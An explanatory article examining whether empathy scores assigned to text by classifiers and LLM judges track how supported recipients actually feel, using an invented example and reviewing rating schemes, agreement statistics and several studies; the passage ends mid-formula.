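# Do Text-Based Empathy Scores Predict How Supported People Feel?

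## What an empathy score, a feeling of support and a benefit each measure

An empathy score is a numerical rating of how much understanding and concern a piece of writing shows towards the person it answers. In the 1960s, psychotherapy researchers asked trained raters to listen to a few minutes of taped therapy at a time and grade the therapist's responses, as Elliott, Bohart and colleagues recount in *Empathy* (2011). Programs now grade text messages, forum posts and chatbot replies in bulk. Some are empathy scorers, which are classifiers or regression models trained to assign empathy scores to text. Others are LLM judges, which are general-purpose large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, that rate a text against a rubric they are given. Researchers and companies use the results to compare chatbots, tune models and give human helpers feedback on what they write.

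All these uses reflect an interest in whether the recipient, the person who shared a trouble and got a reply, felt supported and was any better off a month later. The recipient usually has no part in producing the score, so it can be only indirect evidence of either outcome.

### One message and two replies

In an invented example, Ruth's mother has just moved into a care home. Late one night, Ruth posts a message on a support forum and texts it to an old friend: "Mum went into the home on Monday. My brother says I gave up on her. I've driven past twice and can't make myself go in."

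A stranger on the forum answers: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. It sounds as if you're carrying grief and guilt at the same time, and your brother's words must have hurt. Of course it's hard to walk through that door. What feels heaviest tonight?" The friend texts back: "He did two Christmases in four years. Ignore him. I'm driving you Thursday."

An empathy scorer would very probably rate the stranger's reply far higher than the friend's. The stranger's forum reply names Ruth's emotions, restates her situation and ends with an open question, while the friend's states a fact, gives an instruction and offers a lift. Such scoring is often based on the EPITOME scheme from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020), which classes a reply that only gives advice as communicating no empathy.

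An onlooker is anyone who rates an exchange without having been in it, whether crowdworker, expert or model. A human onlooker might agree with the scorer, or might give the friend credit for the lift and rate the two replies equally. Ruth has information that neither of them has. She nursed her mother for those four years, the friend saw it, and she can tell from "two Christmases" that somebody kept count. She may well prefer the friend's text, but she may also find it brisk on that particular night and reread the forum reply instead. The wording of the two replies isn't enough to predict which she will do.

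Ruth might go in on Thursday and sleep properly for the first time in a week, or the visit might be dreadful. How she is doing a month later is separate from how either reply felt when she read it.

### Three places to look for empathy

Psychotherapy researchers met this problem long before anyone scored text by machine. Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, a psychologist who built on Carl Rogers's client-centred therapy, addressed it in *The empathy cycle* (1981) by dividing empathy into three successive phases. First, the helper resonates inwardly with what the other person is going through. The helper then tries to convey that understanding, and finally the other person takes it in and is aware of being understood. Elliott and colleagues use these phases to sort measures by who does the rating: therapists report their own resonance, observers rate expressed empathy, and clients report received empathy.

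Any of these can be high while another is low. *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) describes the "slippage points" where this happens. A helper may be closely in tune but judge it the wrong moment to say so, or the session may end first. What the helper does express may reach the other person with something added, lost or changed. Ruth's friend may have resonated strongly but expressed very little. The stranger's paragraph might express a good deal of empathy, but Ruth has read many forum replies and might take it for boilerplate. Barrett-Lennard expected measures from different phases to correlate moderately at best, and thought a very close fit would be a reason to doubt the measures. He also reasoned that received empathy should have the most direct link to any benefit, because it is the last step before one.

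Barrett-Lennard does not count it as expressed empathy when a helper mirrors someone's words with a concerned manner but has no inner response to them. A rater who has only the text cannot check for that response, so in work on text, expressed empathy has to mean what an onlooker can identify in the words. By that definition, a pasted template or a chatbot's output can get the top score.

Research on social support adds further quantities, which are easy to mistake for these and for one another.

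| Quantity | Meaning | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed empathy | The understanding and concern that an onlooker can identify in the words of a reply | A crowdworker's grade for the forum paragraph |
| Felt empathy | The recipient's own report of feeling understood and cared about (Barrett-Lennard's "received empathy") | Ruth's answer when someone asks whether the stranger understood |
| Felt support | The recipient's report that a particular exchange left them feeling supported | Ruth's rating of the texts with her friend, that night |
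| Enacted support | Supportive acts as people actually perform them, whoever reports them | The drive on Thursday |
| Received support | The supportive acts that a person reports getting over some period | Ruth's tally of calls, lifts and offers for the past month |
| Perceived support | A general belief that others would help if needed | Ruth's confidence that somebody would turn up |
| Later wellbeing | Mood, distress or functioning some time afterwards | Ruth's sleep and spirits in a month |

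Felt empathy and felt support usually occur together, but Ruth could feel that the stranger understood her perfectly and still feel alone with the problem. A neighbour who leaves soup on her step without a word might make her feel supported but not understood.

The word "perceived" causes the most confusion. Perceived support is a standing belief about one's relationships. A typical questionnaire item, reproduced in the National Cancer Institute's guide to such measures, *Social Support*, is "There are several people that I trust to help solve my problems". Ruth might give that item the same answer before and after both replies. Perceived empathy refers to a particular exchange, and researchers differ on whose perception it describes. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), independent readers rate the replies. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging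 Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) includes a "Perceived Empathy" framework in which onlookers guess how far a reply would make the other person feel understood. In *Are You Really Empathic?* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), the term refers to the perception of the speaker in the conversation. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for reports from people who had been receiving messages from an exercise-coaching chatbot. Only the last two usages concern felt empathy, so a reader has to find out who gave a "perceived empathy" rating before drawing conclusions from it.

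Other terms are also used inconsistently. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) uses "felt empathy" for what the helper feels, which is at the opposite end of Barrett-Lennard's sequence from the empathy the recipient perceives. The National Cancer Institute's guide classifies people's reports of the help they got as "enacted support", which blurs the distinction between an act and a person's memory of it. That distinction matters for research on why received and perceived support differ.

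### The inference from score to benefit

Anyone who reads a benefit off an empathy score relies on three premises:

1. The score measures expressed empathy dependably.
2. Expressed empathy tracks what the recipient feels.
3. What the recipient feels tracks later wellbeing.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expressed empathy may differ from the empathy that people seeking help perceive. They say that collecting ratings from people in distress is hard and carries ethical risks, and they defend the substitution by citing psychotherapy research that links expressed empathy to good outcomes. The ethical concern is reasonable, but because nobody asked Ruth, any conclusion about how supported she felt depends entirely on the premises.

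Each premise can fail on its own. A scorer that mistakes sarcasm for warmth does not measure expressed empathy. If Ruth takes the blunt text as devotion while every onlooker grades it low, expressed and felt empathy differ. And a reply might comfort her so well that she puts off the visit for another month, so her relief that night would poorly predict how she fares later.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies measurement theorist Michael Kane's account of validity to machine-learning scores. On this account, validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score rather than to the instrument, so the same score can be valid for one purpose but not for another. To test an inference from a score, researchers state it exactly, list the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence on those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. A course that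 wants to know whether its trainees name feelings in their messages needs only the premise about expressed empathy, while a company that advertises its chatbot as good for lonely people needs all three premises.

### How strong is a link?

Most evidence on these premises consists of correlations. The correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. Suppose a scorer gives four replies the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the four recipients rate how understood they felt as 2, 1, 4 and 3. The ratings generally rise with the scores, but two neighbouring pairs are out of order, so *r* is 0.6.

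Squaring *r* gives the variance explained, which is the share of the spread in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Here it is 0.36, or 36 per cent. "Explained" is a statistical term and does not imply causation. An *r* of 0.3 corresponds to only 9 per cent. If both quantities follow a joint bell-shaped distribution with an *r* of 0.3, the recipient whose reply scored higher will also be the one who felt more understood in about 60 out of 100 randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

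Correlations do not pass intact along a chain of premises. Imagine that empathy scores correlate at 0.7 with felt empathy, and felt empathy at 0.7 with later wellbeing, both of which would be impressive. If the scores carry no information about wellbeing beyond what felt empathy already carries, the correlation between score and wellbeing is the product, 0.49. Without that assumption much more is possible. For links of size *a* and *b*, the correlation between the two ends can lie anywhere in the range

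*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)),

which for two links of 0.7 stretches from −0.02 to 1. Two strong links are compatible with no connection at all between the ends.

It is safer to compare the score directly with what it stands in for. The score's criterion validity is how well it predicts that quantity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how developers evaluate AI agents, divides criterion validity into concurrent and predictive forms. A concurrent test would compare a scorer's grade with Ruth's own rating from the same night, while a predictive test would compare it with her wellbeing a month later.

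### When two raters agree

Correlation doesn't show whether two raters using the same scale give the same scores. If one scores every reply exactly one point higher than the other, *r* is still 1. Raw percentage agreement can also mislead, since raters who give most replies the same grade will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck by taking the observed proportion of matches, subtracting the proportion expected by chance from how often each rater uses each grade, and dividing the difference by its maximum possible value. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

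If two raters grade twelve replies as 0, 1 or 2 for empathy, and each uses every grade four times, chance alone would produce matches on a third of the replies. If they match on eight of the twelve, kappa is (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), or 0.5. But plain kappa treats small and large disagreements alike, a weakness that *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS* points out for ratings of how hospital staff treat patients. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit for smaller disagreements. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* (Li, Gao and Yu, 2023) gives the formula for the common quadratic weights, which divides the distance between two grades by the largest possible distance, squares the result and subtracts it from 1. On a scale from 0 to 2, grades one step apart earn 0.75 and grades two steps apart earn nothing.

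If the four mismatches in the example are all one step apart, weighted kappa is 0.75. If one rater gives 0 and the other gives 2 in all four, it drops to zero, even though the raters still agree on eight of the twelve replies. Kumar and colleagues use this quadratic weighting for empathy ratings, but kappa can mislead when nearly all the ratings fall in one category.

### Consistent and wrong

Agreement between raters is a form of reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement. Validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critique of LLM judges, explains that random error damages reliability, while systematic error damages validity. A program that counted feeling words would be perfectly reliable, because it would give the stranger's paragraph the same score on every run. It would not be a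 valid measure of empathy, because it would give the same score to a paragraph that listed Ruth's feelings in order to mock them.

Reliability still matters because random error lowers correlations. In classical test theory, the expected observed correlation between two measures is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, even a perfect underlying correlation would appear as about 0.63. A weak correlation between scores and recipients' ratings can therefore mean that expressed and felt empathy differ, or only that one of the measures is unreliable.

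The consistency of recipients' ratings is hard to check by comparing raters, because only Ruth can report what she felt. Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018) faced a similar problem in *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*. They regarded third parties' ratings as a weak form of ground truth, the term for the ratings or outcomes that researchers train a score on or check it against, so they asked writers to rate their own empathy with people in the news. Those ratings capture the helper's side of Barrett-Lennard's sequence, not the recipient's, but the method for checking their consistency can also be used with recipients. Each person answers several questions about the same feeling. The researchers then split the questions at random into two halves and calculate the correlation between them. The average correlation over many such splits shows how consistent the answers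 are.

### Between people and within one person

A correlation across many people need not hold within any one of them. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* illustrates this with typing. Faster typists may also be more accurate, because good typists are both, but a single typist may make more errors on days when she hurries. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, discusses the mistake of applying a group result to individuals, called the "ecological fallacy".

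The same reversal can occur with empathy. People who regularly get warm replies may be happier on average than people who don't, perhaps because they have good friends and steadier lives. But Ruth may get her warmest replies in her worst weeks, when everyone can see that she is struggling, so warmth and misery rise together in her diary. Neither pattern shows how a warmer reply would have affected her on the night she wrote. A developer tuning a chatbot towards higher empathy scores needs to know that causal effect, and measuring it takes an experiment that varies the reply and then asks the person who received it how they feel.

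## Expressed empathy: how software scores it from text

An empathy scorer learns to reproduce people's ratings, so what we can learn about Ruth from its scores depends on who gave those ratings and what they were looking for. One widely used set of ratings comes from EPITOME, a scheme that Sharma and colleagues published in 2020 along with a classifier trained to apply it. Researchers still use both. For example, *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) scored chatbot replies with a retrained copy of the classifier.

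### The EPITOME rubric

Sharma and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to adapt rating scales from face-to-face therapy to short written replies, where raters cannot hear a voice or see a face. Their rubric covers three mechanisms for communicating empathy. In an emotional reaction, the helper expresses warmth, compassion or concern. In an interpretation, the helper conveys an understanding of what the other person is feeling or going through. In an exploration, the helper asks about feelings or experiences that the post left out. A reply scores 0 for each mechanism that is absent, 1 for each that is weak and 2 for each that is strong, for a total between 0 and 6.

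The difference between weak and strong is mostly a matter of how explicit the wording is. The paper gives these examples of answers to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack:

| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

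Helpers can also earn a 2 for interpretation by describing a similar experience of their own. Replies that only give information or advice score 0 on every scale, as do abusive replies.

The stranger's forum reply to Ruth does very well on this rubric. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" states the helper's own feeling, which earns 2 for emotional reaction. "Grief and guilt" and "must have hurt" specify what Ruth may be feeling, so the interpretation also gets 2. The closing question, "What feels heaviest tonight?", is harder to score. A strong exploration has to name the feeling or experience it asks about, and this question doesn't, so a strict rater would give it 1. The total is 5, or 6 from a more generous rater.

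The friend states no feeling, makes no guess at Ruth's state of mind and asks no questions, so the text scores 0. The rubric has no separate category for practical help, though a lenient rater might see concern in "I'm driving you Thursday" and give it a 1. The friend could have scored 5 by opening with "So sorry, that must hurt. What happened?", but Ruth would find the question strange because the friend already knows what happened.

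### From labelled replies to a trained classifier

The labels came from eight crowdworkers whom the researchers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. Each had 30 to 60 minutes of phone training, plus feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Working as outside readers, they labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit and from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and highlighted the words behind each decision. Their agreement, measured by average pairwise kappa, was 0.69.

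The classifier uses two copies of RoBERTa, a language model that converts text into lists of numbers. One copy encodes the post and the other encodes the reply. If *S* and *R* hold the results, with 768 numbers for each word or word fragment, the next step computes

*R* + softmax(*RS*ᵀ / √768) *S*.

The classifier measures how well each fragment of the reply matches each fragment of the post, and the softmax function turns these matches into weights that add up to 1. The classifier uses the weights to mix information about the post into its representation of the reply, and a final layer assigns level 0, 1 or 2. Each mechanism has its own separately trained network.

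The score depends mostly on the wording of the reply, and the post it answers matters less. When the researchers trained the model on replies alone, accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the mechanism and the platform. The loss was larger on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, reaching 8 points for explorations on Reddit. A reply such as "This must be terrifying" can therefore get much the same score whether or not it fits the person who receives it.

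On TalkLife, the classifier matched the crowdworkers' labels for 80 per cent of emotional reactions and about 87 per cent of interpretations and explorations. These figures slightly overstate the classifier's skill, because most replies contain no interpretation, and answering "none" every time would match 78 per cent of the TalkLife interpretation labels. Its errors included missing a brief "Sorry to hear that!" in a reply full of instructions and treating "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation.

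Sharma and colleagues also scored 235,000 TalkLife exchanges and looked at how support seekers responded. They were 79 per cent more likely to follow a supporter within a day of a reply that scored at least 1 than after a reply that scored 0. Strongly empathic replies generally received 45 per cent more likes, but strong explorations received 44 per cent fewer likes and 47 per cent more replies. These responses are the paper's closest measure of how recipients judged the replies, but they can't show that the wording caused them, and a like may only be polite. The result for explorations also makes the 0-to-6 total hard to interpret, because the total combines features that people responded to differently.

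### Ratings of whole counselling sessions

An older design scores a whole counselling session instead of a single message. It grew out of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Supervisors already had coding manuals for checking whether counsellors were practising the method properly, including the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code. MITI coders count specific behaviours, such as open questions, and give overall ratings for qualities that include empathy (*Intervention Fidelity of Telephone Motivational Interviewing*).

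*Rate My Therapist* (2015) used software to predict the overall empathy rating from speech and language in drug and alcohol counselling. Trained raters had scored 200 sessions from 1 to 7, based on their impression of the whole session. The intraclass correlation was 0.60, which roughly means that 60 per cent of the variation in ratings reflected differences between sessions and the rest came from disagreement and error. Agreement was better when the researchers sorted sessions into high and low empathy, with a kappa of 0.74. This was easier than ranking similar sessions because the groups' average scores were far apart, at 5.90 for high and 2.16 for low.

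Later systems automated more of the process. *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that takes a raw recording, works out who spoke when and what they said, and gives the therapist feedback. In an abstract in the Society for Implementation Research Collaboration's *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference* (2017), David Atkins presents a similar system trained on 356 sessions with detailed coding. Its pilot used standardised patients, who are people playing clients, rather than clients with real problems. Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, used the language model GPT-4.1 to do the coding and compared its codes with those of trained human coders.

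All these systems are designed to match a trained coder's opinion of the counsellor. Unlike EPITOME's crowdworkers, a coder listening to an hour-long session can hear how the client responds, for example by saying "yes, exactly" or going quiet. But the rating is still the coder's opinion, and it doesn't show whether clients improve after highly rated sessions.

### A language model with a rubric

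An LLM judge needs no training set of its own. The user writes a prompt that contains the conversation, a question about it and a scale, and the model returns a number. Kumar and colleagues, for example, asked their judges "To what extent did the supporter validate their partner's emotions?", with answers on a five-point scale. Anchors describe what particular points on a scale mean. Jisun's judges rated understanding from 1 (no understanding) to 7 (deep understanding).

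One common addition to the prompt is a set of rated example conversations that show the model how to use the scale (few-shot prompting). Another is an instruction for the model to write out its reasoning before it gives a number (chain-of-thought prompting). Kumar and colleagues tried both and used few-shot prompting for their main analysis. Users can inspect the written reasoning, but the number may not have followed from it.

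The choice of rubric can favour one of Ruth's replies before the judge has processed either. One of the four rubrics that Kumar and colleagues tested has a question about practical support that explicitly includes offers of direct assistance, so the friend's offer of a lift would score well. Another has a question about unsolicited advice, and "Ignore him" would count against the friend.

An LLM judge doesn't have to be trained on ratings, but its developers still need some to check it against and to adjust the prompt. Kumar and colleagues used ratings from three experts. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) built a judge that picks the more empathetic of two replies to a patient's message or calls them equal. They checked its choices against those of three men with prostate cancer who had undergone the same operation as the patients in the dataset.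 These men had more in common with the recipients than most raters do, but they were still judging replies to someone else's message. The judge's prompt also does not define empathy, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

None of these targets, from EPITOME's labels to the three patients' choices, is the recipient's own feeling. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues' *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) is a partial exception. It trains new empathy scorers on 45,283 examples from several datasets, of which 2,160 (less than 5 per cent) come from SENSE-7, which records how empathic people found an AI in their own conversations with it.

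### Scores as experimental results

Researchers also use these scores to decide whether an intervention worked. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, tested HAILEY, a program that suggests sentences peer supporters can add to their replies or use in place of their own as they write. They randomly assigned 300 TalkLife users to write with or without it. Both groups first received basic training in empathy, and each participant then answered ten existing posts. Replies written with HAILEY available averaged 1.77 out of 6 on the EPITOME scale, against 1.48 without it. The paper reports this difference of 0.29 points as a 19.6 per cent increase in empathy.

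Other TalkLife users also compared replies from the two groups. They judged the HAILEY group's reply more empathic 47 per cent of the time and the other group's 37 per cent of the time, and rated the rest equal. So the gain wasn't purely a product of the classifier, although it looks more modest in these human ratings.

The trial took place outside the TalkLife platform in 2021, using posts from 2012 to 2020, and the people who wrote those posts did not take part or receive the replies. As in the EPITOME paper, Sharma and colleagues say clearly that they measured expressed empathy, not the empathy a seeker might have perceived. They tried to narrow the gap by choosing raters from TalkLife, who might seek support there themselves.

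Some participants' comments point to things the score leaves out. Several thought that empathy was not always the most helpful response, for instance when someone wants concrete action. One complained that the suggestions kept assuming the supporter had been through the same thing as the seeker. EPITOME gives full marks for interpretation to a reply that describes a shared experience, so such a suggestion can raise the score whether or not the experience is real. A supporter who accepted it without having had the experience would be telling the seeker something untrue, as would any chatbot that wrote it.

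In a small side experiment, another 30 participants could ask to see an automatic empathy score for their draft. The classifier and the human raters gave conflicting results, and the researchers called the effect ambiguous. Thirty people are too few to settle why the results conflicted, but one would expect the score to be less reliable when writers can see it, because they can start writing to raise it.

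Luo and colleagues used two LLMs as judges in a similar way, on replies to 163 messages that patients had sent through a hospital portal. Both judges chose the AI-written or AI-edited reply over the physician's own in more than 90 per cent of comparisons. They agreed much less when both replies came from an AI. Among replies generated with Mistral, one judge chose edits of the physician's reply in 54 per cent of pairs and replies written from scratch in 7 per cent, while the other chose the replies written from scratch in 75 per cent. Either judge alone would have produced a clear winner, so the reported result would have depended on which one the researchers used.

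### Length, range and resolution

The physicians' replies in that study averaged 66 words, and the AI edits contained between 28 and 53 per cent more medical facts, so length may account for part of the judges' preference. Jisun measured length bias in a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judge's rating of understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7, was about 0.67 points higher for every extra hundred words. In one experiment, an intervention shortened a model's replies from about 100 words to 66, and the judge's rating fell by 0.40. After Jisun adjusted for length and for differences between prompts, the fall was 0.13 and not statistically significant.

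Shi and colleagues found a related weakness when they used GPT-4o as a judge. They had it generate pairs of replies to the same question, one empathetic and one not, with similar practical content. They then balanced the lengths and toned down stock apologies. GPT-4o put 57 per cent of these pairs in the same order as human raters did, which is little better than chance. When the alternative was a short, neutral reply, it matched the human order 99 per cent of the time. Averaging the two kinds of pair gives 78 per cent, which hides the poor result on the closely matched pairs. The difference can't be put down to length alone, because the short replies were also less warm. Some of the disagreement on the close pairs is probably noise in the human ratings, since each reply received only three to five. Still, GPT-4o was much better at telling warm replies from curt ones than at choosing between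 two careful replies, which is what developers need a judge to do when they compare good chatbots.

Other scorers err in the opposite direction. Shi and colleagues tried a warmth score called SOCIOT on eight handwritten replies. "Just OK." got the highest score, 0.187, and the longest and most sympathetic reply got the lowest, 0.091. This narrow range would matter less if the replies were in the right order.

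Jisun's retrained EPITOME classifier never assigned the middle level for interpretation in 617 test replies, so its scale from 0 to 2 effectively had only two values. It had few examples of that level to learn from, because weak interpretations make up only 3 per cent of the original labels. The classifier also cut off its input after 64 tokens, or word fragments. If a long reply starts with practical matters and expresses sympathy only in the third paragraph, the sympathy doesn't affect the score.

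Another of Jisun's tests comes closer to what a recipient might care about. It used 16 handwritten pairs of equally warm replies, in which one reply named the person's specific experience and the other acknowledged it generically. The classifier scored the specific reply higher in 11 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. In this small test, the classifier did not reliably distinguish a reply written for Ruth from one that would suit anyone.

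### Definitions that do not transfer

Datasets meant to measure empathy often measure different things. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) examined 18 prediction tasks from nine datasets. The tasks included EPITOME's three mechanisms, counselling behaviours, writers' own empathy for people in the news, and emotions in dialogue. For each of the 306 ordered pairs of tasks, they trained a model on the first task and then the second, and compared it with a model trained only on the second. If two tasks measure much the same thing, training on one should improve performance on the other, or at least not reduce it.

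Significant losses were much more common than significant gains, which were rare. To find out why, two of the researchers rated how detailed each task's definition of empathy was and how directly its labels matched that definition. These ratings predicted the results better than the amount of data or the similarity of the texts. Training first on tasks that directly labelled specific components of empathy helped most and did the least harm. Lahnala and colleagues classed EPITOME's tasks as "abstractions" because an onlooker reduces each mechanism to a rating of none, weak or strong. Training on another task first did not significantly improve results on any abstract task.

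The ratings of definitions were partly subjective, and transfer can fail for technical reasons. The researchers kept most of the model fixed and trained only small added layers, so a different method might have transferred more. But the results do not support the assumption that a scorer that works on Reddit posts will measure the same thing in a companion chatbot's replies. Shi and colleagues pooled different kinds of text, rescaling ratings of news essays, counselling answers, conversational turns and chats with an AI to a 0-to-1 scale. This exposes a scorer to more kinds of text, but a 0.7 from one source may not mean the same as a 0.7 from another.

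### A higher score and six human readers

Developers who tune a model towards a higher empathy score usually assume that people will notice the improvement. In an August 2026 study, Jisun tested the steps behind that assumption separately, using steering, a technique that changes a language model's internal activity while it writes. Jisun took 100 exchanges that EPITOME's labellers had rated 2 for emotional reaction and 100 that they had rated 0, recorded a model's internal activity as it processed each one, and subtracted the average for the 0 group from the average for the 2 group. The difference is a direction in that activity associated with emotionally warm replies. Adding a multiple of it as the model writes should make the replies warmer.

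Jisun steered three small open models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on 50 prompts, 40 emotional and 10 neutral. The retrained EPITOME classifier and two LLM judges scored the replies. In Qwen, the classifier's score for emotional reactions rose by 0.29 on the scale from 0 to 2, about a quarter of the gap between Qwen's ordinary replies to emotional prompts and its replies to neutral ones. The rise was 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. One LLM judge also scored Qwen's replies differently under the strongest negative and strongest positive steering, but the other did not.

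This result is somewhat circular because the direction and the classifier that measured its effect both came from EPITOME's labels. Jisun points out that a rise in the score could reflect more emotional vocabulary instead of more empathy, and that only human readers could tell the two apart.

Six unpaid volunteers compared pairs of replies without knowing which was which. Sixteen pairs were handwritten to test the volunteers, with one reply in each plainly warmer or showing more understanding. Excluding answers of "same", the volunteers picked the warmer reply in 23 of 42 judgements and the more understanding one in 21 of 47, about what guessing would produce. They then compared eight of Qwen's steered replies with the unsteered versions. They chose the steered reply 13 times and the unsteered one 16 times, and answered "same" 19 times.

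The panel noticed no difference in the steered replies even though the score moved, but it also missed the handwritten differences, so it might well have missed a real one. Jisun describes the change for human readers as unmeasurable on this panel, not as zero. The handwritten pairs may have been poor, the volunteers may have been careless, or contrasts that seem obvious to their writer may not be obvious to other people. A larger or better-trained panel could help separate these explanations, though its members would still be onlookers.

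## Onlookers' judgement: what agreement with human raters establishes

Jisun's panel was too small to support firm conclusions, and recruiting a better one takes time and money. An LLM judge would be an attractive replacement if its ratings were close to those of qualified people. The best evidence that they can be comes from Kumar and colleagues, who compared how experts, crowdworkers and language models rated 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support.

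The conversations came from four datasets, fifty from each, and each dataset has its own rating framework. One of the four is EPITOME. For Empathetic Dialogues, raters judge whether the replies are understanding, relevant and fluent. Perceived Empathy has nine questions, most of them about how a reply would make the other person feel, and Lend an Ear has six about what the supporter did. The four frameworks have 21 questions in total. Three experts, all co-authors of the paper, answered every question independently. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them, which may have raised their agreement a little. Crowdworkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions. The three models performed similarly, and the main results are for Gemini.

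### How close the model came

Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa between one expert and another was 0.58. Between Gemini and the experts it was 0.60, and between the crowdworkers and the experts only 0.33. Gemini also tended to agree with the experts most on the questions where they agreed most with one another. These eight questions show how much the figures vary:

| What the rater judges | Expert with expert | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
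|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the person's feelings (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Offering practical advice or help | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Conveying understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
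| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Questions and advice are easy to spot in a text, and both the experts and the model rated them reliably. Understanding is harder to rate because the rater has to decide whether the words fit what the other person is going through. Gemini's agreement figures are higher than the experts' on both questions about showing understanding, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts with one another individually. For the same reason, Gemini's overall figure of 0.60, against 0.58 for the experts, doesn't show that it is a better judge than an expert. If three experts can't agree on whether a reply shows understanding, the model's agreement with their median is weak evidence that it has measured understanding.

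Gemini did badly at rating dismissiveness, and in the supplementary results no model got a kappa above 0.14 with any version of the prompt. Kappa can be low when a behaviour is rare, which may explain part of this. Still, a company that wants to detect when its chatbot is dismissive would need this rating to work.

The prompt included few-shot examples with the experts' scores and several pages of guidance on empathic communication. Under this guidance, the model should prefer replies that validate feelings before solving problems and that ask permission before advising. Ruth's friend does neither. A developer could reasonably write such a prompt, but some of the resulting agreement comes from telling the model what these experts value.

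The 21 questions also amount to fewer than 21 separate tests. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, an expert's answers to the other questions predicted more than 90 per cent of the variance. The experts were giving close to one overall impression under several names, such as "validated", "seen" and "accepted", so a model that matches them on one will probably match them on the rest.

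### Generous crowdworkers

The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts classed this as dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third thought it showed understanding and a fourth thought it encouraged the person to say more. At least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48 per cent of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, while no two experts disagreed in this way.

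Training didn't close the gap, since even EPITOME's trained labellers were less consistent than the experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give supporters credit for meaning well instead of judging what they wrote. This is an error by the frameworks' standards, but recipients may do the same thing. Ruth knows what her friend means by a blunt text, and that affects how supported she feels.

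### The people who had shared the problem

Participants in the Perceived Empathy experiment had recorded an account of a difficult situation in their own lives, received a reply and rated how it made them feel. Kumar and colleagues took fifty of these exchanges in which a person had written the reply, and compared the recipients' ratings with the onlookers' on six questions, including how understood and cared for the recipient felt. The crowdworkers' ratings agreed with the recipients' at a median kappa of 0.33, and the experts' at 0.11.

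On the same six questions, Gemini's median kappa with the experts was 0.60, while its kappas with the crowdworkers ranged from 0.06 to 0.13. Gemini therefore agreed much more with the experts, whose ratings were further from the recipients' than the crowdworkers' were. A model judge's high agreement with experts may reflect a standard that recipients do not share.

That is still only a possibility, because the study did not compare Gemini's ratings with the recipients' own, and we can't work out their agreement from the other figures. If we treat 0.60 and 0.11 as correlations, which is only roughly right, the formula for two linked correlations gives a possible range of −0.73 to 0.86 between the model and the recipients. The sample was also only fifty exchanges. At that size, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference between 0.33 and 0.11 could shrink a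 good deal in a larger study.

Kumar and colleagues offer another explanation for the result. The recipients mostly gave ratings of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and the crowdworkers were generous too. If both groups inflated their ratings to be agreeable, their ratings would be similar even if they had noticed different things about the replies.

The arithmetic of weighted kappa makes this plausible. For two sets of ratings, kappa with quadratic weights is approximately

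2*rs*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *d*²),

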